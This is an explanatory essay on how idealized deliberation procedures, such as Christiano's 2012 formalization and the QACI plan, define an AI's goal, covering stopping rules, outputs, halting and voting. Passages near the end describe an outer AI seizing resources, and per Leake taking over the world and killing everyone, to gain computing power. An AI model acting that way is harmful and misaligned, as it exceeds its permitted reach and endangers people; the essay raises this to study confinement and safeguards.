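# How an idealized deliberation ends and what it returns: stopping rules and outputs in formal definitions of an AI's goal

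## What is an idealized deliberation procedure, and why must its ending and output be specified?

Indirect normativity is an approach to deciding what goal an artificial intelligence (AI) should pursue. The designers describe a process that would work out what is valuable, and they make the result the AI's goal, instead of writing down what is valuable themselves. The EA Forum reference page *Indirect normativity* gives as its example what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

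Idealized deliberation defines an AI's goal indirectly, and people use it because specifying a goal directly is difficult. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. He therefore has to define in code how much happiness each possible state of the world contains, and he would face much the same problem with justice, freedom or human rights. Philosophers have not settled what these words mean even in ordinary language. With the indirect approach, he instead describes some people and the conditions under which they would think, and leaves them to work out what happiness is.

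A deliberation procedure describes that process precisely by stating who deliberates, in what surroundings, when they stop, and how to read the result. The deliberators are the people, or models of people, who do the thinking. The outer AI is the AI whose goal depends on what they conclude. Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known proposal of this kind, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, starts from humanity as a whole. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started from a single person, and his version is simple enough to examine part by part.

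### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Christiano (2012) set out his procedure in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, an essay on his blog, Ordinary Ideas. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without caveats. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced the essay on the forum LessWrong, he argued on practical grounds that people who face a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and delegate what philosophy they can to someone on a more relaxed schedule, who in his procedure is a hypothetical person.

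The construction begins with detailed data about a real human. The definition picks out the simplest model that matches the data, which Christiano labels H. Nobody has to build or even find H, because once the designers have fixed a measure of simplicity, "the simplest model that fits these data" specifies a definite mathematical object whether or not anyone can compute it.

H then gets a computer, T, with no limit on memory or running time. T is also a mathematical object, and Christiano suggested that it could be a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with an input tape, or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. Leaving one person alone at a terminal to settle ethics seems unwise, and a commenter predicted resentment, mental illness and answers given out of spite. Christiano replied that H would probably begin by using T to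 create a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. The community could consist of copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth, and it may well grow into a civilization.

The outer AI then adopts the result. Christiano summarizes the idea as "adopting whatever values it eventually decides on", where "it" is the modelled human. How does the deliberation end, and what does it return?

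The essay opens with an informal example in which somebody thinks for 100 years, but the formal version has no time limit. Christiano wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long computations, and he noted in *formalizing value extrapolation* that this rules out cutting a computation off after some number N of steps. In effect, the process lasts until the people inside it produce an output, which the short version indicates only with the word "eventually". Christiano also noted that if T enters an infinite loop, H may never get the terminal back. According to the essay, "we cannot provide a complete safety-net" without running into problems of self-reference.

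As for what comes out, "values" turns into something much narrower in the discussion. The program does whatever it likes and then "outputs a number, which the AI aims to control". That number is U. It may seem odd that an AI could control the output of a hypothetical calculation. The idea is that the deliberators can make the number depend on the outer AI's behaviour, for example by simulating the outer AI and scoring what it does, so that good behaviour goes with a high number. (Whether they should return a bare number or a whole utility function is a dispute of its own.)

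Christiano has since moved on from many of the proposal's details. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange about what to call the proposal, he separated two ideas in it. The first is to model a boxed human with the simplest model that fits their observed inputs and outputs. The second is to extrapolate someone's values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment. He thought the second was probably more important and the first was mostly superseded.

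### Five parts and one formula

Any goal of this kind has five parts, and one line holds them all:

U = decode(read(run(deliberators, environment, stopping rule)))

The formula for U is evaluated from the inside out. "Run" simulates the deliberators in the environment until the stopping rule ends the deliberation, then returns the state of the simulated world at that moment. "Read" copies the string of symbols from one particular place in that state, the output channel. "Decode" applies the decoding rule to turn the string into U, which the outer AI can use.

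| Part | What it fixes | In Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators | Who thinks | H, and anyone H creates |
| Environment | Their surroundings and tools | The unlimited computer T |
| Stopping rule | When the thinking counts as finished | No limit on steps; it ends when the program gives its output |
| Output channel | Where the result is | The program's output |
| Decoding rule | What the result means to the outer AI | A number to make high |

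Critics have often criticized the top two rows. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on Bostrom's book, argues that every simplification in the model of the brain becomes an ethical assumption. For example, a designer must decide whether the modelled person should get hungry. Hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, but the capacity to suffer is also part of what makes people care about others. The objection is fair, but a designer who answered it perfectly could still have no goal to give the outer AI, because the bottom three rows can fail independently of the top two.

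In computing, a program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. It halts if it reaches a last step, and otherwise it runs forever. A partial function is a rule that gives an answer for some inputs but not others. Division is an example, since 6 divided by 2 is 3 but 6 divided by 0 is undefined.

All three operations in the formula can be partial. Suppose that the modelled person, Ann, works at a terminal with a file named RESULT. The deliberation stops when she types DONE, the output channel is that file, and the decoding rule interprets its contents as a decimal between 0 and 1. If Ann writes 0.8 and types DONE, U is 0.8. If she never types DONE, "run" returns nothing, even if the file has contained 0.8 for a thousand years. If she types DONE with the file empty, "run" and "read" succeed but "decode" has no input. In the last two cases U is undefined, like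 6 divided by 0. A careful designer adds a default value for the definition to return when the deliberation never stops or leaves no readable output.

The designer has no general method for checking in advance that the procedure will end. As John McCarthy explains in a mailing-list post (McCarthy 2006), Alan Turing showed that a program can sometimes answer whether a computation will halt, but no program always answers correctly. The proof, which *The Halting Problem* explains for beginners, supposes that a perfect checker exists and builds a small program around it that loops forever exactly when the checker predicts that the program will halt. A designer could still prove that a particular program halts, such as a deliberation with a strict time limit. But Christiano's deliberators may write and run any program they like, so the general result applies to whatever they do with T.

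### Acting before the result is known

Some early readers rejected the proposal because the formula seems to call for an absurd amount of computation. One objected in the LessWrong discussion that it relied on "nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware". The reply there was that the outer AI only has to reason about what the procedure would probably return, not run it.

People often reason this way about mathematics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in a few words but which nobody can compute exactly. A mathematician can still use the prime number theorem to work out that this number has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits, so she would be very confident that it is larger than a trillion. She would also say that it is about equally likely to be odd or even. Nothing about the number's size or parity is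 random, but she can hold sensible degrees of belief about both and act on them.

The standard rule for acting on such beliefs is to maximize expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might have, each weighted by its probability. If the deliberation might return any of several utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, and the outer AI gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then an action a has expected utility

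E[U(a)] = p₁·u₁(a) + p₂·u₂(a) + …

and the outer AI takes the action with the highest total. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes a value learner along these lines: it has probabilities over possible worlds and, for each world, over which values are correct.

This differs from guessing the result and acting on that guess. In an invented example, the outer AI assigns probability 0.6 to result P and 0.4 to result Q. A drastic action scores 1 under P and 0 under Q, and a cautious one scores 0.8 under P and 0.9 under Q. An AI that predicted the likeliest result, P, and then maximized it would take the drastic action. The outer AI takes the cautious action because its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84, compared with 0.6 for the drastic one.

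Christiano and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about whether this is enough. Kosoy thought the approach was worth exploring but saw a problem. Exactly predicting a very long deliberation might be computationally infeasible, so the AI would need approximate predictions, and it is hard to say what makes an approximation valid without having specified the goal in some other way. Two utility functions can differ by one symbol and rank futures in opposite orders, so calling an answer "nearly right" requires some measure of which differences matter, which is close to what the deliberation was supposed to supply. Christiano agreed that exact prediction was infeasible. He replied that the system would maximize U(a) given its uncertainty about U, without trying to predict how U behaves, and that this captured the right notion of approximate prediction.

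It seems to me a good reply to the worry as she put it, since the weighted sum doesn't depend on how similar P and Q are.

 It does move the difficulty to the probabilities, which have to come from somewhere.

Christiano's essay argues that an AI can have well-founded beliefs about U even if it cannot grasp U's exact form. If the AI can follow any reasoning that people can follow, the essay says, it will know to avoid what people suspect U would rate as bad, such as torture. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* challenged that condition with an example. In the example, the definition replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and defines H by a brute-force search for the data behind the hash. H and U stay the same. People can still tell that U probably rates torture as bad, but an AI that has only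 the formal definition cannot, unless it breaks the hash.

Christiano answered that the AI could use the models humans already have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI with modest computing power could form a usable model of a human, and wondered how anyone would answer its questions when nobody can formalize "torture". The objection is strongest for an AI that knows little besides the definition. An AI that had already learned a good deal about people would have a starting point, but it would still have to recognize, as Christiano put it, basically what is going on in the definition. Another commenter warned that an AI that finds no shortcut might consume enormous resources to actually run the procedure.

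Because the outer AI calculates expected utility, a gap in the formula also matters before the deliberation reaches it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the deliberation never ends. One term of its sum is then 0.05 times an undefined value, so the whole sum is undefined. The designer can supply a default value or tell the AI to ignore such cases, but either instruction has to be in the definition from the start.

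### What "long enough" leaves open

People often say informally that the AI should do what we would want after thinking about it for long enough. This doesn't specify a stopping rule. Deliberation could end after a set number of years, when the deliberators announce that they are done, or when their views stop changing. Christiano leaned towards the last of these in his exchange with Kosoy, where he wanted reflection to continue until we expect it to have converged adequately. That explains why a designer would choose a long deliberation, but the designer still needs a test for whether the convergence is adequate.

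The choice of when to stop matters if the deliberator's views keep changing, and there are reasons to expect this. Christiano himself observed that a deliberator with a seemingly infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that the situation was hypothetical, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter added that early decisions about the environment would shape later ones, so the process could be chaotic. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with "how long do we run the simulation?", which nobody has strong intuitions about. The post concedes that the modelled person's moral philosophy might stabilize in the long run. If it did, the exact stopping date would not matter as long as the designer chose one late enough.

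The phrase also leaves the output unspecified. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. This makes the result a judgement about worlds, but it leaves out when the reflection ends and where to find the judgement. Even careful readers of the 2012 proposal describe its output differently. *Superintelligence 21* describes it as what the virtual human would report as his value function, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it as a utility function that a brain comes up with after centuries, whereas Christiano described a number. A programmer would write a different decoding rule for each description.

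Ann's case shows both gaps. Suppose she keeps a notebook. In year 100 its last line is "reduce suffering first". In year 200 she crosses this out and writes "protect what people have chosen for themselves". In year 300 she adds a long computer program and notes that one of its pages contains a mistake. A designer who ends the deliberation at year 100 gets a different goal from one who ends it at year 200. A designer who waits until year 300 has to decide whether the result is the last sentence, the program as it stands, or the program with a correction that Ann has not written.

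## Should the deliberation run for a fixed time?

A designer who doesn't want to judge whether Ann has finished can set a time limit. If the deliberation always stops after 100 years, "run" always returns something, so the outer AI's expected-utility sum has no undefined term for a deliberation that never ends. This doesn't rely on the deliberators to announce anything.

A fixed time limit only works if the designer counts the right thing. Ann has the unlimited computer T, so time can be measured in at least three ways: by the calendar in her room, by the years that pass for any people she simulates on T, or by the number of steps in the whole calculation. Suppose the definition uses her calendar, and T's answers reach her instantly however long the computation. She could simulate a civilization that thinks for a million years and have its report on her first day, so "100 years" puts no real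 limit on the thinking. And if she starts a program that never finishes, her next moment never comes, so she never reaches year 100 and the deliberation never ends.

Counting steps avoids this. If the definition stops everything, including T, after N steps, the deliberation ends whatever Ann does. T is then no longer unlimited, which is why Christiano didn't want this kind of cut-off. The loss may be small, because nobody has to run the calculation and the designer can write down an enormous N, such as 10^1000. But Ann needs to see the count, since one careless program could use up all the steps she has left.

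The deadline may also arrive while Ann is editing her answer. Suppose RESULT contains 0.15 and she decides to change it to 0.85. She deletes the 1, and time runs out before she types the 8. The file now contains 0.5. Because that is a valid decimal between 0 and 1, the default value isn't used, and the outer AI gets a number that nobody chose.

The usual database method for handling half-finished changes would work here. Ann writes in a draft file, and a save command copies the whole draft to the output channel in one step. The definition uses the last saved version, or the default value if she has never saved one. A visible countdown helps her finish in time, but in a community it also shows every faction when the last save will happen. Whoever saves last then determines the result, unless the factions have agreed who may save.

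### QACI: many short intervals

A designer could ask a real person for a week of work and use that week many times over, instead of putting one person in a simulated room for a century. This is the idea of the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Tamsin Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents it as a conversation between characters from an anime series.

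1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a random file, several gigabytes long. This file is the "question". It is so long and so random that the same file is very unlikely to exist anywhere else.
2. A person, the user, opens the file and has a set time in which to respond. In an early version this was a day, and Leake later suggested about a week.
3. The user records an answer on the computer. In reality the file is noise, so there is nothing in it to answer.
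4. The AI starts only after this. Its goal depends on what the user *would* have answered if the file had contained some readable question instead.

The order of events matters. An AI that could put questions to a living user might look for one that manipulates the user into an easy answer. Here the interval is already over when the AI starts, and the designers write the first question themselves. (The definition still has to find both files inside a mathematical model of the world, which is a hard problem of its own.)

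A week is too short to work out what is valuable, so the definition chains the intervals together. The first question is a fixed text, such as a request for an action that saves the world. The user thinks about it for a week and writes notes. The next answer is what the user would have written if the original file had contained those notes, and each later answer is defined from the previous one in the same way. The chain ends at the first answer that starts with an agreed phrase, for which Leake suggests "okay, i'm done for sure:". The definition evaluates the rest of that answer as mathematics.

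A hundred years of work takes about 5,218 such weeks, but no user lives through more than one of them, so nobody grows old or spends decades in an artificial world. In every link, the same person starts on the same morning, opens the file, finds the notes and gets to work. The disadvantage is that what each user learns survives only in the notes, and nobody can read a century of notes in a week. The users would have to organize them well, perhaps by building software inside the file that later users can run.

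Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, also require every replacement question to be exactly as long as the original random file, with shorter texts padded with zeros. A file of fixed length has only finitely many possible contents. If the same notes always lead to the same answer, a chain that doesn't finish must eventually repeat a file and then cycle forever. The chain may therefore never end, even though each interval is short. A designer could cap it at 5,218 links and add a default value, which would give the whole deliberation a fixed duration.

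A character in the dialogue worries that a truck might hit the user during an interval, breaking the chain. Leake answers that users can set up large networks of intervals instead of a single chain, so that later users notice a missing or incoherent answer and work from the others. If, for illustration, each week fails with probability 1 in 1,000, a single chain of 5,218 weeks finishes without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. With three copies of each week and independent failures, the probability that all three copies of a given week fail is one in a billion, and the chain finishes more than 99.999% of the time.

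Assuming independence is generous here, because all the copies are versions of one week in one person's life, and a blind spot that affects one copy probably affects the rest. Redundancy protects well against accidents, such as the user being hit by a truck, but poorly against mistakes that the user can't see.

The "set interval" is also not strictly fixed. The definition looks for the signed answer closest in time after the question, so the interval lasts until the user saves an answer. Leake and Persson's account of this search includes no one-week limit, so "about a week" is in effect an instruction to the user. If the user never saves an answer, the search can extend to later times, when, as Leake points out, some other AI might have planted answers of its own.

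QACI is still only a proposal. Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake developed it, described it in 2023 as its best candidate for a formal goal. As of October 2026, the formalization from that year appears to be the fullest version. Leake and Persson believed it had most of the critical details, though they offered several definitions only tentatively. One open problem on Leake's list is that someone might launch a dangerous AI during one of the hypothetical weeks. She did not claim to have solved the separate problem of building an AI that would take such a formula as its goal.

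### How long is long enough?

More time gives the deliberators more chances both to find their mistakes and to go wrong. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people in an ideal environment might become very twisted in ways nobody can yet predict, for instance because social pressures among them turn bad. He concluded that we can't use such a process as a *definition* of human values, since we already know ways it could fail.

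One reply to Armstrong was that the deliberators can consider this problem too. They could quarantine part of their community and examine it from outside, so they should avoid any failure that somebody can anticipate. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He thought they might notice a problem too late, after they had altered themselves. Including many different kinds of people would help them notice more, but it would also create more social dynamics that could go wrong.

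QACI's weekly restarts partly address this worry, since each user comes fresh from ordinary life, but the notes can still drift. Leake's dialogue mentions "weird memetic selection effects", where the ideas that last over thousands of links may be the ones users are most easily persuaded to copy.

A toy model shows how the two effects trade off. The model is purely illustrative. Suppose the chance that the deliberators have corrected their errors by year t is 1 − e^(−t/20), and the chance that they are still uncorrupted is e^(−t/500). If the two are independent, the chance that the result is good is their product:

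P(t) = (1 − e^(−t/20)) × e^(−t/500)

After 10 years P is about 0.39, because the deliberators have probably not found their errors yet. After 500 years they have almost certainly found them, but P is only 0.37 because they have probably become corrupted. P peaks at about 0.84, near 65 years.

To find the peak for other rates, write a for the correction time (20 here) and b for the corruption time (500 here). The slope of P is zero when e^(−t/a) = a/(a + b), so the best stopping time is a × ln(1 + b/a). With these numbers that is 20 × ln 26, or about 65 years. Other guesses give quite different answers:

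| Correction time a (years) | Corruption time b (years) | Best stopping time (years) | P at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 500 | 65 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 111 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 500 | 251 | 0.43 |

Nobody knows either rate or has an obvious way to measure it, so a designer can't use the model to justify choosing 65 years. But the model suggests that a designer who has the rates roughly right should err on the long side. In the original version, stopping 35 years early reduces P to 0.73, while stopping 35 years late reduces it only to 0.81.

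Even that depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that the risk of corruption is the same every year. Most of it might instead fall in the first decade, while the deliberators are still setting up their institutions. If they got through that decade uncorrupted, waiting longer would add little risk. The second assumption is that corruption is permanent. If the deliberators can detect it and recover, as the reply to Armstrong supposes, P need not fall at all.

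The model also depends on the more basic assumption that some changes of mind are corrections and others are corruptions, and that there is a fact about which is which.

### When two durations disagree

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that we can always draw this distinction. He is criticizing what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealization. A definition of an AI's goal need not rest on this view, but it requires the same choice of process.

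He first compares people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a special slot. We could make the robot much smarter, then check the slot to see whether its values had changed. People have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions that the process is supposed to turn into coherent values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the process produces, and there is no moral truth independent of it. So we can't test the process by asking whether it preserved the person's values or found the moral truth.

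Carlsmith then considers three ways to pick out the right process and finds problems with each. They can also be applied to durations. In the example of Ann's notebook, the question is whether her real view is the one from year 100, about reducing suffering, or the one from year 200, about protecting people's choices.

The designer could favour the better-informed result, a standard that doesn't depend on Ann's attitudes, but this wouldn't determine when to stop. Ann at year 200 has read and thought more than Ann at year 100, and Ann at year 300 has read and thought more still. Carlsmith asks of a process in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, "Why not a billion years?" He also points out that the order in which someone reads books or has experiences might change the views they end up with, even if they get to everything eventually. Equally well-informed versions of Ann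 at year 200 could therefore disagree.

Alternatively, the designer could ask Ann today how long she would like to deliberate, but she may have no settled opinion. After one conversation she might choose 100 years, and after another she might choose 200. Asking her which conversation to trust raises the same problem again. If the designer takes her first answer as final, she can never find out that she chose badly.

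The remaining option is to ask the idealized Ann. At year 100 she thinks that suffering matters most, so she will probably approve of the process that led her to this view and regard the next century as a decline. At year 200 she will probably regard that century as progress. Carlsmith thinks such self-approval is too easy to produce to settle anything, since someone who brainwashed you into maximizing paperclips could also make you grateful for it.

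An AI designer might be content with a process that is merely better than relying on their present self, though Carlsmith says explicitly that he is asking for more than that. If both of Ann's results are much better than anything the designer could write down today, an arbitrary choice between them might not be a disaster. Carlsmith suggests that we may be able to tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy, because different idealized selves could still agree on a lot. For example, hardly any would want to spend everything on eating bricks. Likewise, Ann's two results probably agree that torture is bad, and an outer AI could favour actions that both rate highly.

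This is only somewhat reassuring, because an outer AI that simply maximizes the result has no reason to stay within the area of agreement. With a 100-year deadline, it pursues "reduce suffering first" even where this overrides what people have chosen, and it treats the objection that would arise in year 200 as irrelevant.

### Waiting until the answer settles down

Christiano replies with the test of adequate convergence from his exchange with Kosoy. If Ann's views are practically the same at years 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000, nobody needs to defend one date against the others. This is a convincing answer to the objection that a deadline is arbitrary, provided that the views do settle. Carlsmith grants that they might, and that very different processes might even reach similar conclusions, but he regards this as a hope, and neither his essay nor Christiano's reply shows that it is true.

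Stable views are not necessarily good ones either. Carlsmith describes people who would choose to lock in their beliefs early, which would make their views stable but leave them permanently ignorant or deceived. In the toy model, too, deliberators who become corrupted never recover, so a designer who looked only for stability might mistake their corruption for success. The test needs something more, such as agreement among several groups that start out differently and work separately. That would be better evidence than one group's failure to change its mind, though the groups could all share a mistake.

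Christiano seems to have become more cautious about definitions of this kind. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, a writer who is apparently Christiano agrees that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't really work as a definition of goodness, but calls it a useful heuristic. Carlsmith's reply refers to the commenter's own 2012 post, which had sketched such a process in detail. The commenter recommends "little baby steps", with the people at each step approving the next. People might first remove the risk of extinction and the worst kinds of conflict, and then let those safer people decide how to continue. The commenter also admits that the heuristic loses its value after a few steps, once the most obvious problems are fixed and there are still hard questions about which idealization is best.

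This suggests that the designer should set only the first period in advance. Ann gets one year, and then chooses the length and conditions of the next period. Her choice is better informed than the designer's, but the total length is no longer fixed, and the procedure ends only if she eventually decides not to continue.

Carlsmith gives a different reason not to let the deliberation run too long. He imagines a ghostly civilization that grows out of copies of himself and explores ideas for as long as it likes. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to it. As it becomes more alien, he still wishes it well but loses confidence that its values have anything to do with his. A designer who shares this reaction might prefer 100 years to a million, even without any sign of corruption, because people today could still understand what Ann thinks after a century.

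### What a long deliberation costs to compute

A definition that specifies a million years of thought is no harder to write than one that specifies a week, though the outer AI needs computing resources to work out the result. It doesn't have to simulate the deliberation, since it can act on probabilities about its outcome. But better probabilities lead to better actions, so it may have a strong reason to use resources to improve them.

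The earlier example of results P and Q shows how strong the incentive to spend resources on computation can be. The outer AI's best choice in that example was the cautious action, with an expected utility of 0.84. If it could learn the true result first, it would take the drastic action under P, for a utility of 1, and the cautious action under Q, for 0.9. Its expected utility would rise to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Suppose that spending some fraction of its resources on computation reduces the final utility by the same fraction. The AI would then gain by spending any amount less than one eighth of its resources to learn the result, since seven eighths of 0.96 is 0.84.

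The deliberators might well consider using resources this way monstrous, and the outer AI could probably guess this without simulating anyone. If the goal covers everything that happens in the world, an expected-utility maximizer has to weigh the damage against the benefit of knowing more. The danger is greatest early on, when the AI is powerful enough to seize resources but still knows little about what the deliberators would object to.

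The later version of QACI doesn't have this protection, because its formula scores the action the AI outputs but not what the AI does to the world while calculating. Leake says that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone in it to get more computing power. Her plan therefore depends on confining the AI so that it can affect the world only through its output, and on having it halt after it returns a single action.

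A detailed simulation may also be a moral problem, because the simulated deliberators might be conscious. If they are, an AI that simulated a difficult week thousands of times to predict the notes would create thousands of people who live through it. Rough guesses would avoid this, and the early version of QACI expected the AI to use only as much detail as it needed. It also assumed that a properly designed AI would care about what happens inside its computations as well as outside them.

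Shortening the deliberation reduces the resources an AI needs to predict it only if the limit is low enough to constrain the deliberators as well. A cap of 10^1000 steps guarantees that the definition has an answer, but no physical computer could run that many steps, so an AI that tried to simulate the deliberation exactly would run out of matter and energy long before reaching the cap. A designer worried about this needs a separate limit on the resources the outer AI may use for prediction.

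## Can the deliberators decide for themselves when they are done?

A deadline applies whether or not Ann has finished. An alternative is self-declared halting, where the deliberation ends when the deliberators give an agreed signal, such as the word DONE at Ann's terminal. Christiano's procedure works this way, since it lasts until the people inside it produce an output. So does a QACI chain without a cap, which ends at the first answer that opens with the agreed phrase.

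Unlike a designer writing today, Ann in year 130 knows whether she is halfway through an argument. Her signal is also easy to define, because "the first moment at which DONE appears" specifies a definite point in the simulated world if DONE ever appears. But she can give the signal at the wrong time or never give it, and in a community other people may want to give it for her.

### The signal and the rule for giving it

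One person at a terminal can end the deliberation with an agreed word. For a community, the designer must decide who may vote to stop, how many votes are enough, and how long the votes must stand. A simple rule is to stop at the first moment when at least q of the n voters have supported stopping throughout the previous w days. Ann's rule is the case where n = q = 1 and w = 0.

Voters can withdraw their support during the waiting period, and the count of days restarts if total support drops below q. Once the period ends, they can no longer withdraw it, because "run" has returned the state of the world at that moment and nothing later affects U.

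People should also vote on a particular text, because otherwise they might agree to stop while someone is still rewriting the answer. The designer can make each vote apply only to the version currently saved in the output channel, so that a new save cancels all the votes. But then anyone who can save a new version can keep the deliberation going forever, so the right to save needs as much protection as the right to vote.

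### Stopping too early

Ann might type DONE because she is tired, or because she sincerely but wrongly thinks she has finished. Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* why the second mistake is hard to catch. He considers someone seeking reflective equilibrium, where their moral judgements and principles fit together and they no longer want to change any of them. They stop when they approve of their morality by its own standards. They start from their original values, but the test for stopping doesn't use those values, so a monstrous morality can pass if it is consistent.

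Mistakes also tend to end the process. In Armstrong's example, someone has to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom, which is difficult. If they drop one of the two values, the problem becomes much easier, and the missing value is unlikely to come back. Or they might explore a possible future so attractive to them that they overwrite their objections to it. In both cases they lose the value or objections that would have kept them thinking.

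A waiting period helps with mistakes that fade. Suppose that once every ten years Ann wrongly becomes convinced that she has finished, and that these convictions last 30 days on average, with the same chance of fading every day. The probability that one of them outlasts a waiting period of w days is e^(−w/30), which is about 5% for 90 days. But over 1,000 years she has about 100 such convictions, and the deliberation ends at the first one that outlasts the waiting period, so the chance that it ends by mistake in that time is about 99%. With a waiting period of a year, that chance is about 0.05%.

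The waiting period has to be this long because stopping too early is a much worse mistake than continuing too long. Ann can't restart once she stops, but if she continues she can still stop later. The extra year does almost no harm, since the deliberation is hypothetical and nobody outside is waiting for her.

Armstrong's cases are worse because the conviction doesn't fade. If one in a hundred of Ann's mistaken convictions is permanent, she has about a 63% chance of forming at least one permanent one within 1,000 years. No waiting period would be long enough to expose it, so the designer would need some check on the content of her answer.

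Armstrong lists several broad remedies. The designer could reduce errors in the process, specify the right values in advance, keep the result close to the starting point, or work out what bad endpoints look like and exclude them. Specifying the right values in advance would make the deliberation unnecessary. A commenter proposed another remedy, a rule that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality less complex. This rule would catch someone who drops either culture or freedom. Armstrong replied that he had once suggested something similar.

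It would also catch some people who are making progress. Another commenter gave the example of someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races and then adopts one set for everybody. Their morality is now simpler, and most of us would call it better. A designer who requires complexity protects Ann against losing values but makes some good simplifications harder to adopt.

### Never stopping

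Ann may be unable to signal. She could die, or start a program on T that never returns control to her. She may also be able to signal but never have a good reason to do so.

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay about how people reflect on their values, describes two kinds of people whose idealized values are under-defined. This means that no account of what they value is uniquely correct, even given every fact about them. The first kind still feels uncertain about what to value after reflecting under ideal conditions. If Ann is like this and is honest, she never types DONE. The second kind becomes confident, but in very different values when small details of the conditions change. If Ann is like this, she types DONE every time. Her signal is therefore evidence that she is confident, but not that she would have reached the same answer under slightly different conditions.

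Some who replied to Armstrong doubt that values have an endpoint. Kaj Sotala suggested that if values are an adaptation to people's surroundings, including their society, they will keep changing for as long as the society does. He thought it might be better to ask what we want the overall process to look like than what final state we want. On this view, DONE records the deliberators' values at one moment, and there may be no reason to choose that moment over another.

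Another commenter described how someone could improve their situation one step at a time and then notice that it was worse than when they started. The same could happen to Ann as she revises. If she prefers draft B to draft A, C to B, and A to C, she always has a reason to make one more change.

She could also never stop because her answer keeps getting better. Suppose that the answer is worth 1 − 1/t after t years, and that an answer she never submits is worth 0. Her answer is worth 0.9 in year 10 and 0.99 in year 100, and it would always be better a year later. If she always waits for the better answer, she never submits one and gets 0. One reply to Armstrong proposes stopping when the expected benefit of another round of reflection no longer justifies the resources it would use. This makes sense for real people, who have other uses for their time and computers. It doesn't help Ann, who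 gives up nothing by taking another year.

An outer time limit deals with all these cases. The deliberators can stop whenever they like, but if the calculation reaches N steps, the definition uses the last version they saved, or the default value if they saved nothing. In the example above, Ann now has a best date, the last one before the limit.

Any deliberation that reaches the limit still has the problems of a fixed duration. A very large N makes this less likely when people only need more time. It doesn't help someone who keeps cycling through the same drafts, because the draft she has saved when time runs out depends on the step count.

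### When a faction controls the signal

In a community, the number of votes needed determines both who can end the deliberation and who can prevent it from ending. With 100 voters, the trade-off is exact:

| Rule | Smallest group that can end it | Smallest group that can prevent it from ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any one voter | 1 | 100 |
| Majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 11 |
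| Everyone | 100 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to 101, so a higher quorum makes it harder for a hasty faction to end the deliberation but easier for an obstructive one to prolong it. If any voter can stop the deliberation alone, the most impatient or fanatical person does so, and their text becomes the AI's goal. If everyone has to agree, one stubborn person can hold out until the outer time limit.

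A quorum also offers little protection if people can make more voters. Christiano expected H to fill the environment with copies and emulations, and a faction could copy its own members to gain votes. If a faction has 30 of the 100 voters, adding 41 copies gives it a majority (71 of 141), and adding 110 gives it exactly two thirds (140 of 210).

The designer could prevent this by giving votes only to the people on an original list. But in Christiano's version that list contains one name, and in any version the founders may understand less than the people who come after them. The designer also has to decide who votes when a founder is copied. If both copies of Ann claim her vote, the definition needs a rule for choosing between them, and the designer has to write that rule before Ann exists.

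A good voting rule does not help if a faction can change the record of the votes. Since T has unlimited computing power, whoever first builds a sufficiently capable program on it might be able to forge everyone's signals. It would be safer to put the counting in the definition itself, out of reach of any software the deliberators write. But the deliberators then couldn't fix the rule if it turned out to be bad, and no method of counting would protect against a program that persuades the voters.

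What happens at the time limit also affects the bargaining. If the definition returns the last saved version, the people who saved it have little reason to compromise. If it instead returns the default value when the voters have not agreed, then under the nine-tenths rule any 11 people who prefer it to the majority's answer can get the default by withholding their votes until the limit. A default that nobody wants gives the voters more reason to agree, but the consequences are worse if they don't.

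### What the halting problem rules out

A fully specified deliberation either reaches DONE at some step or never does, even though Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will halt. If the deliberation does reach DONE, anyone who runs it for long enough will find out. If it hasn't stopped after a trillion steps, they may still not know whether it will stop at the next step or never.

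The designer can therefore define U like this:

U = the deliberation's output if it stops, and d otherwise

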